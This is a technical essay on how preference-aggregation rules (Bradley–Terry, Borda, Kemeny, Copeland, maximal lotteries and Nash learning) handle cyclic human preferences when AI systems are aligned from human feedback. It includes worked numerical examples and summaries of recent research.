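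Nash learning achieves a distortion of exactly D. Borda scoring always has a worse guarantee. For large κ, its distortion is at least about κ, twice the optimum. Borda's distortion never exceeds D², which is about 5.5 at κ = 4.6.

The reason for the square also explains why cycles cause trouble. Write U for average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that, for any two responses x and y,

(κ/4) U(x) − (σ(κ) − 1/2) U(y) ≥ p(x,y) − 1/2.

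If at least half of users prefer x to y, then U(y) is at most D times U(x). A Condorcet winner beats every rival, including the response with the highest average utility, so that highest utility is at most D times the winner's. In a cycle, whichever response is ranked first loses to another, and the bound has to go through an intermediate response. If a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, then U(c) is at most D times U(b), which is at most D² times U(a). The proof for Borda scoring also takes two steps, comparing the Borda winner with the average of the pool and then the pool with the best response.

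Using the actual percentages in the uneven cycle gives a better estimate. At κ = 4.6, the inequality becomes 1.149 U(x) − 0.49 U(y) ≥ p(x,y) − 1/2. Suppose the system always gives b, and a has the highest possible average utility, 1. The 55 percent majority for c over a then implies that U(c) is at least 0.47, and the 75 percent majority for b over c implies that U(b) is at least 0.418. Choosing b therefore loses at most a factor of 2.39. The same method gives upper limits of 2.64 for choosing a and 3.81 for choosing c.

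By this measure, the Borda winner is the safest single choice in the uneven cycle, and its guarantee is almost as good as the 2.34 that Nash learning offers for every population. These figures are upper limits, so the true worst cases may be smaller and could conceivably rank differently. The figures for the cycle also cover only one set of win probabilities, and Borda scoring can do much worse in other populations.

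### When the system must stay close to the original

Developers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far tuning moves a system from the original model. If they limit this divergence, a fair test compares a method's average utility with the best average utility available within the limit.

This limit can greatly increase the distortion of RLHF. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. For example, let κ be 4.6, and suppose 96 percent of users value a popular response at 1, a decent one at 0.22 and a niche one at 0. The remaining 4 percent value the niche response at 1 and the others at 0. The average utility is about 0.21 for the decent response and 0.04 for the niche one.

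Now suppose the popular response makes up 99 percent of the comparison pool. The niche response beats it 4.9 percent of the time and the decent response beats it 4.6 percent of the time, because a few devoted supporters produce more wins than a mild liking among many. The niche and decent responses are so rarely compared with each other that the decent one's easy wins in those comparisons barely affect the fit, so the reward model scores the niche response higher.

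That would do no harm if the system could give the popular response, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the original model almost never gives it and splits its answers between the other two. The KL limit then prevents the system from shifting to the popular response but lets it choose freely between the remaining two. RLHF picks the niche response and delivers about a fifth of the average utility it could have. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases grows exponentially with κ.

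The example needs a comparison pool very unlike the system's own output. The two may be similar when developers sample candidates from the system they are training, and nobody has yet worked out RLHF's distortion for that case. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, whatever the value of κ. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models with a Bradley–Terry fit, does not draw them independently because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in all these cases.

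Nash learning keeps the guarantee D in all these settings. The proof needs only one step, because the output does at least as well in pairwise comparisons as any other behavior within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. However, when preferences cycle, Nash learning generally returns a mixture of responses rather than a scale.

### How to compare one person's utility with another's

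Averaging utilities makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues build this in by assuming that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same κ. The second assumption treats more careful annotators as if they cared more. Suppose two annotators feel equally strongly, but one picks the better response 99 percent of the time and the other, who works faster, only 90 percent. With κ fixed at 4.6, the careful annotator's choices imply a utility difference of 1 and the fast one's imply a difference of only 0.48, so the fast annotator would count for less than half as much.

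Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make the comparison explicit by giving each person's utility a weight. They cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if a society's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

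The choice of weights can reverse the result. In the population where c has the highest average utility, suppose we halve the stated utilities of the bca and cab groups, perhaps because we suspect they use the scale more freely. The totals per 100 people become about 37 for a, 29 for b and 26 for c. The order changes from c, b, a to a, b, c, although nobody's ranking has changed.

Annotators' comparisons cannot show whether their utilities share a common scale, because halving one person's utilities and doubling that person's κ leaves every choice probability the same. Low distortion is therefore a good reason to prefer a rule only if one already accepts that these utilities are comparable between people. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximize the weighted sum while limiting the harm to any person or group, but this requires knowing each person's preferences, which pooled data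 do not provide.

### When the scale contradicts everybody

Borda, Kemeny and Copeland disagree about the uneven cycle, but all three put x above y if everyone with a ranking prefers x to y, a property known as Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a fitted linear reward, which is a weighted sum of fixed features, can violate this property under a wide class of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

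Training on majority verdicts does not fix the failure. According to the same paper, any linear method that uses only the winner of each majority contest must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. The paper proposes leximax Copeland instead, which considers only rankings that the features can express and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. It also reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists and the features can express it. In the uneven cycle, it would still need a way to break the tie.

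Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a one-voter case. In a numerical version of that case, an annotator values responses by half their accuracy plus their warmth. Response P has accuracy 1 and warmth 0, Q has 0 and 0, and R has −0.1 and 0.1. The annotator therefore values P at 0.5, R at 0.05 and Q at 0, and ranks them in that order. A linear reward is then fitted to the annotator's comparisons, with two weights whose squares must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in accuracy, so the best fit puts a weight of about 0.998 on accuracy and only about 0.055 on warmth. R then scores −0.094 and falls below Q, although the only annotator prefers R to Q.

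Because the weights are limited, fitting the comparisons with large differences leaves little weight for the others. Without that limit, a linear reward could reproduce one annotator's ranking perfectly. Disagreement among several people imposes a similar limit on its own, because the loss penalizes large score gaps wherever annotators are divided. The reward can then give the wrong sign to a small difference on which everyone agrees.

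More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. In both cases, three voters and two features are enough for the failure to occur. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers of a fixed size. Their examples use carefully placed responses, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

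They also found a way to make linear rewards agree with unanimous preferences by changing the data instead of the model. Each comparison can be represented as an arrow from one response to the other in the space of features. If the arrows all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, the fitted reward agrees with every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs that nobody compared. The proof requires at least two voters who want different things. If the lengths vary, the fitted reward can again violate a unanimous preference, even when the arrows point in all directions equally often.

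A developer can easily rescale the arrows to the same length, but may need to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to cover all directions. Real data will meet the condition only approximately, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how close the data must come to meeting it.

The repaired fit has a form similar to the one in Harsanyi's theorem. When there is some change that every voter would welcome, a linear reward that respects all unanimous preferences must be a weighted sum of the voters' own linear rewards. But the loss determines the weights, and nobody has judged whether they are fair.

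Even with the repair and ideal data, the fitted reward can contradict a majority ranking that a linear reward could have expressed. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If slightly more than half of voters want one direction and the rest want another, following the majority gives the larger group everything, and a tiny shift in numbers would reverse the result. A fitted reward can settle in between. Supporters of Borda scoring argue similarly against the Kemeny ranking's sudden jumps, and supporters of majority rule can give Risse's reply.

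### What each rule takes for granted

The choice between these rules depends on which loss matters most, and the win probabilities do not determine that. A developer who chooses a scale for the uneven cycle also chooses one of the value judgments in the last column.

| Rule | What it minimizes | Result on the uneven cycle | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit (Borda order) | Error in predicting individual choices | b, a, c | Average support against the pool matters more than any one contest |
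| HodgeRank | Squared error in the majority margins | b, a, c | The cyclic part of the margins should count as a tie |
| Kemeny | Individual judgments overruled | a, b, c | Every judgment about a pair counts equally, so the smallest majority should give way |
| Copeland | Squared error after rounding each majority up to unanimity | Three-way tie | A narrow majority counts as much as a large one |
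| Best guaranteed average utility | Upper limit on the loss of average utility | b first, with κ = 4.6 | Utilities are comparable, and one person's gain can make up for another's loss |
| Weighted sum of utilities | Loss of weighted utility | Depends on utilities and weights that the comparisons do not reveal | Someone may decide how much each person's utility counts |

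## Targets that keep the disagreement instead of ranking it away

A developer who doesn't want to force the uneven cycle onto a scale can instead align the system to a probability distribution over responses, a set of acceptable responses, a ranking with gaps, or a different target for each group of users. These targets discard less of the disagreement than a single score does, but some of them don't determine which response the system should give.

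### A lottery that breaks even against every response

A maximal lottery can be defined through a game in which two players each secretly pick a response, and the player whose response the majority prefers wins that majority's margin. In the uneven cycle, a wins 0.2 against b, b wins 0.5 against c, and c wins 0.1 against a. A player who always picks the same response will lose to an opponent who notices, so players do better by picking at random. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability such that a player who picks accordingly doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent picks. Germain Kreweras proposed it in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn later developed the theory.

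In the uneven cycle, the lottery has to break even against all three responses. If π(a), π(b) and π(c) are the probabilities, then

against a: 0.1π(c) − 0.2π(b) = 0,
against b: 0.2π(a) − 0.5π(c) = 0,
against c: 0.5π(b) − 0.1π(a) = 0.

So c is twice as likely as b, and a is five times as likely as b. Since the probabilities sum to 1, they are 0.625 for a, 0.125 for b and 0.25 for c. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so in the even cycle each response gets one third.

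The Borda winner, b, gets the lowest probability. The lottery includes b only to counter c, which beats a, and b beats c so heavily that a small probability is enough. Perversely, if support for b over c rises from 75 to 85 percent, the probability of b falls from 12.5 to 10 percent.

There is still a strong case for the lottery. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) prove that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets two conditions, and that no rule without randomness meets both. First, if two groups would each accept the same lottery, the combined group should accept it too. Second, adding variants of one option should not change the probabilities of the other options. Three exact paraphrases of c, which were enough to change the Kemeny ranking, would therefore share c's 25 percent.

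Near-copies are less harmless, because they can change the lottery however close they are to the original, as Halpern and colleagues note. Suppose 50.1 percent of annotators prefer a to b, so the lottery always gives a. Someone then adds a paraphrase of b. If 50.1 percent prefer the paraphrase to a, and 50.1 percent prefer b to the paraphrase, the three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and the probability of a drops to 33 percent. The risk is greatest when contests are nearly tied. In the uneven cycle, a near-copy that changed the win probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point would barely affect the totals.

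The lottery is also linked to Arrow's theorem. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) let a group compare lotteries as well as single options, and do not require the group's preferences to be transitive. Under their assumptions about how people compare lotteries, exactly one method treats everyone alike, respects unanimous preferences, and compares lotteries using only people's opinions about the options in them. Its top choice is the maximal lottery. But the last condition does not keep the probabilities stable when an option is removed. In the uneven cycle, the lottery picks *a* 2.5 times as often as *c*. If we remove *b*, it always picks *c*, because *c* beats *a*.

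### Training a system toward the lottery

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same game to whole AI systems. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts p(y,y′), the share of people who prefer y to y′. They then look for the policy π, the system's probabilities of giving each response, that solves

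max over π, min over π′, of the average of p(y,y′),

where y comes from π and y′ comes from a rival policy π′. The best policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival, which is the same as having an average margin of at least zero. For a single prompt, this policy is therefore the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the equivalence and shows that it still holds when some annotators are indifferent, provided that they choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response comes first, the developer has to correct for that.

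Nobody can list every possible response, so Munos and colleagues train the system by self-play. In one version, the preference model compares the system's current response with one from a blend of the current and original systems, and the model's prediction serves as the reward. On a summarization task, the best version won about 60 percent of its comparisons with a system trained by RLHF. They caution that the comparison is not quite fair, since the two systems learned from different kinds of model. The judge was also a single AI model, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method handles disagreement among people.

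One clear advantage of a preference model over a reward model is that, with enough data, its estimate of p(a,b) doesn't depend on how often b appears in the candidate pool. Oversampling the balanced response, which changed the Borda ranking, would therefore not change the lottery. With limited data, the estimates will still be worse for pairs that rarely appear.

Some dependence on the original system returns when developers penalize the new system for moving away from it. With a penalty of strength τ, the solution satisfies

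π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(p(y,π)/τ),

where μ(y) is the original probability of y and p(y,π) is its average win probability against the system's own responses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

The penalty can change which response the system gives most often. Suppose the original system gives the three responses of the uneven cycle equally often. With τ = 0.01, the trained system gives a, b and c about 64, 15 and 21 percent of the time, which is close to the lottery. With τ = 0.5, the figures are 35, 36 and 29 percent, so b is the most common. A strong penalty keeps the system near its original behavior, so p(y,π) is almost the Borda score of y against the original responses. A developer who adopts Nash learning to avoid the Borda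 ranking can therefore end up with that ranking anyway by choosing a strong penalty.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also reports a direct test on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on 2,048 comparisons from simulated people and prompted for a favorite color. In the earlier example of five people and three colors, the model answered red almost every time after RLHF, but after training with a self-play method it answered blue, the majority's favorite. When the experimenters removed green, the RLHF answer switched to blue, while the self-play answer stayed blue. In the even cycle, self-play produced each color about 33 percent of the time, while RLHF produced green every time, although green had no overall advantage in the population.

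These experiments show that training can reach the lottery when there are three one-word answers, but not how well it works on long responses, where the system has to learn the win probabilities of pairs nobody has compared.

### When the solution mixes responses

Liu and colleagues showed that, without ties or a penalty, Nash learning settles on a single response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. If it were not, a majority would prefer some other response, and a rival could win more than half the time by always giving that one. When there is no Condorcet winner, the solution mixes at least three responses.

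A cycle alone does not make Nash learning produce a mixture of responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 percent of the vote, so Nash learning always gives the fourth.

They describe the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but whether a minority's favorite appears depends more on the pattern of majorities than on the minority's size. In the earlier 60–40 split between abc and cba, for instance, the system always gives a. Large groups of voters nearly always have a Condorcet winner, so if annotators resemble them, Nash learning will usually give the same response whenever a prompt is repeated. Brandl and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the rule randomizes only when there is no clear winner. They also cite simulations with up to 30 options in which the lottery chose among fewer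 than four on average.

The Nash solution changes gradually while the majorities cycle, but it can jump from a mixture to a single response when the cycle ends. Munos and colleagues point out that when three groups of nearly equal size form a cycle, a tiny change in their sizes can completely change a reward-trained system's response but only slightly changes the Nash solution. In the uneven cycle, as support for c over a falls from 55 percent toward 50 percent, the probability of a rises smoothly to 71 percent. Once support drops below 50 percent, a becomes a Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to 100 percent.

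### Whether a lottery escapes the money pump

In the standard pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone with cyclic preferences over three contracts is offered them one at a time. Fishburn replied that such a person can still have a best option once lotteries are available. Brandl and Brandt explain that someone who could choose any mixture of the three contracts would pick the unbeaten mixture and have no reason to trade it away. They also quote Fishburn's complaint that the pump "applies transitive thinking", in the form of money, to a world that is not transitive.

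This reply partly works for the bakery question with the loan advertisement. The maximal lottery gives x, a and b one third of the time each, and never gives y, which everyone likes less than x. Its average margin is zero against x, a and b and positive against y, so average margin gives no reason to pay to swap the lottery for any of them.

But a user receives only one response drawn from the lottery. If that response is b, two thirds of the annotators would rather have y. A developer who then held another vote could still lead the group from x to a to b to y. The lottery protects the group only if the developer treats each draw as final. Gustafsson thinks that only the options still available matter, and on that view a group with cyclic preferences is as exposed after the draw as before.

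In the uneven cycle, the lottery's answers are also less popular on average than always giving a would be. When the system gives a, 55 percent of annotators would prefer c. When it gives b, 60 percent would prefer a, and when it gives c, 75 percent would prefer b. On average, about 61 percent would prefer a particular alternative to the system's answer, compared with 55 percent if it always gave a. The lottery is guaranteed to be unbeaten only against alternatives chosen before the draw is seen.

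Even then, a majority might vote against the lottery. Take the earlier utilities for the even cycle, in which the cab group values its second choice, a, at 0.9 and the other groups value theirs at 0.1. The lottery is worth about 0.63 to the cab group and 0.37 to each of the others. Always getting a is worth 1 to the abc group and 0.9 to the cab group, so two thirds of the population would vote to replace the lottery with a. The average margin between a and the lottery is zero, but it counts preferences between a and each individual draw, not between a and the lottery as a whole.

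Brandl and Brandt rule out such cases by assuming that people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better result. The cab group would then be indifferent, and the vote would be tied. But Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that this assumption can make a consistent person's preferences cycle. For someone who ranks four options A, B, C, D from best to worst, a 55 percent chance of A, with D otherwise, beats a guaranteed B 55 percent of the time. The guaranteed B beats a 30 percent chance of A, with C otherwise, 70 percent of the time. Yet that last lottery beats the first, winning 45 percent of the time and losing 38.5 percent.

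This defense of the group gives its members cyclic preferences they did not have before. Fishburn would not have objected, because he denied that rational preferences must be transitive, but anyone who considers cyclic preferences irrational in a person will find the defense odd.

A lottery may also be more acceptable when people face it often. Brandl and colleagues think randomization suits small, repeated choices, such as where coworkers have lunch, better than the election of a president. The bakery question comes up many times for a chatbot's developer, but each user may ask it only once.

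Sometimes the probabilities can be used as shares of a resource instead. In an example by Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose among budget proposals, their majority preferences form a cycle, and the solution is a blend of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. A developer could similarly divide an answer's length among several topics. But blending a firm no with encouragement would probably produce something like the balanced answer, which the lottery for the uneven cycle selects only one time in eight.

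### Models that store the cycle

Nash learning needs a model that can represent cyclic win probabilities. A network that reads both responses together can do so, but comparing K candidates takes a number of passes that grows with K². The General Preference Model instead computes a vector v(y) for each response separately and then combines the vectors:

s(y,y′) = v(y)ᵀ W v(y′), p(y,y′) = σ(s(y,y′)).

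The matrix W is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of s.

In two dimensions, the vectors are arrows of equal length, and s is proportional to the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. The even cycle fits perfectly if the three arrows are 120 degrees apart and the scale makes each s equal to log 2. But no fourth arrow can beat all three, because an arrow beats only those less than 180 degrees ahead of it, and three arrows in a cycle never fit inside a half-circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle for which no response can beat every member.

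Their remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score:

s(y,y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′).

A response that beats everything can now simply have a high r. The model also reproduces the uneven cycle exactly. The scores are about 0.07 for a, 0.23 for b and −0.30 for c, and arrows 120 degrees apart add 0.57 to the log-odds of each majority's choice. For example, the total for a against b is 0.07 − 0.23 + 0.57 ≈ 0.41, which gives 60 percent. HodgeRank makes the same kind of split using margins instead of log-odds, but this model keeps both the scores and the cycle.

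Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid model on artificial data with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Half of the six pairs involve the fourth response, so a model that had learned only its superiority and had to guess on the rest would get about 75 percent right. The hybrid and a four-dimensional General Preference Model both reached that level first and then learned the cycle, but the hybrid was faster and ended up more accurate. The two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle.

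The gains were small on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains are weak evidence that the hybrid found cycles in human preferences. The benchmark tests whether a model can distinguish good answers from bad ones, which doesn't require modeling cycles. On the larger base model, removing one of the hybrid's design features sometimes raised the score by more than half a point, which is most of the hybrid's lead over Bradley–Terry.

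A developer also can't use the size of the cyclic part to measure how much the population's preferences cycle. That part contains ranking information unless the vectors average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found that in one trained model they did not.

Even a perfect model of the win probabilities doesn't determine what an AI system should do. Given the same probabilities for the uneven cycle, Borda scoring picks b, the Kemeny ranking puts a first, and the maximal lottery gives a mixture. Huang and colleagues turn their model's predictions into behavior with a version of Nash learning that emphasizes the ranking part early in training and gradually raises the cyclic part to full strength. With the smaller preference model, this raised the system's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 43.0 to 44.75 percent. That result supports the training schedule, but it doesn't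 settle which target a divided population should get.

### The smallest set that beats everything outside it

A developer could instead aim for a set of responses, such as the Smith set, which is the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. Without ties, it is the same as the top cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that winner. In the even and uneven cycles, it contains all three responses.

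This target suits people who think majorities express what a group wants but accept that those majorities may not single out one response. It follows every majority between a response in the cycle and one outside it, but does not favor any response within the cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the remaining responses also fall into layers. Each layer is either a single response or a cycle, and every response in a higher layer beats every response in a lower one. A single score can therefore rank the layers without contradicting any majority between responses in different layers.

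However, the set may be large and may contain bad responses. In the loan example, it includes y, the response with the advertisement. Nash learning never uses responses outside the set, and here it also leaves out y.

One mistaken estimate can also greatly enlarge the estimated Smith set. Suppose the majority ranks a hundred responses consistently, but a small panel wrongly finds that a narrow majority prefers the last response to the first. The responses now form one long cycle, and the estimated Smith set grows from one response to all hundred. A developer who uses the set also needs a way to choose within it, such as the original system's probabilities or facts about the user.

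### What everyone agrees on

The unanimity ordering puts one response above another only if every annotator prefers it. This ordering cannot cycle when each annotator ranks the responses. If everyone prefers x to y and y to z, then everyone prefers x to z, so nobody prefers z to x.

Unanimity fits the view that only individuals have preferences, since "everyone prefers x to y" is a statement about individuals. It also gives a developer a useful check. In the loan example, it establishes only that x is better than y, but that is enough to reject the advertisement. The check has to be separate from the reward model, because a fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference.

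The ordering does not rank any pair in the even or uneven cycle, because people disagree about every pair. It is also sensitive to mistakes. If everyone prefers x to y but each annotator has a 1 percent chance of pressing the wrong button, 300 annotators will all give the right answer only about 5 percent of the time. If a system changes its response only when everyone approves, each annotator has a veto, and whoever chose the original response has most of the influence.

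A developer could accept large majorities instead of unanimity, but then cycles can return. If each person ranks the responses, the majorities in a cycle of n responses cannot all be larger than (n − 1)/n. A rule that counts only majorities above 90 percent thus prevents cycles among up to ten responses. For a hundred responses, the threshold has to be 99 percent, which is hardly easier to reach than unanimity.

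### Separate targets for groups and contexts

If a cycle comes from hidden context, the obvious remedy is to record that context and train a separate target for each context. A system told whether the user has savings could encourage a would-be baker who has them and warn one who doesn't, without a lottery or a cycle. This works only if the context explains the disagreement and the developer collects it from both annotators and users.

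Separate targets also make sense if the annotators value different things. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual method sorts annotators into groups by demographics or by patterns in their answers, and fits a reward model to each group. Another method skips the sorting and fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the win probabilities. For the even cycle, three equally weighted models with the rankings abc, bca and cab would reproduce them.

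The developer still has to decide how to use the models. The system could show several answers side by side, write a statement that all the groups might accept, let users choose a model, or pick one at random for each conversation. Picking at random resembles a rule called random dictatorship, which draws a person and gives that person's favorite response. Its results can differ greatly from a maximal lottery. The table applies both rules to the two populations used earlier to produce the uneven cycle:

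| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery, either population | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Random dictatorship, population with 10% bac | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Random dictatorship, population with 10% cba | 45% | 30% | 25% |

Random dictatorship represents people in proportion to their numbers. With two opposed camps of 60 and 40 percent, it gives the smaller camp's favorite 40 percent of the time, while the maximal lottery never does. But pooled comparisons alone aren't enough to calculate it, as the last two rows show. And if only 1 percent of people want a response that everyone else considers terrible, random dictatorship still gives that response 1 percent of the time.

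Matching each user to a suitable model avoids the randomness of a lottery. In the even cycle, every user could get their first choice, which is impossible if everyone gets the same response or the same lottery. Developers can go further and estimate a separate reward function for each user. Few users supply enough comparisons for that, so the methods Halpern and colleagues describe assume that each person's tastes are a different mixture of a few shared components.

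But a user's favorite answer may not be good for them or for others. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. The system would always tell the cautious third of users to keep their jobs and the third who want encouragement to quit. A target fitted to the user also leaves out everyone else's interests. If the would-be baker plans to borrow the money from a relative, that relative has a stake in the system's answer.
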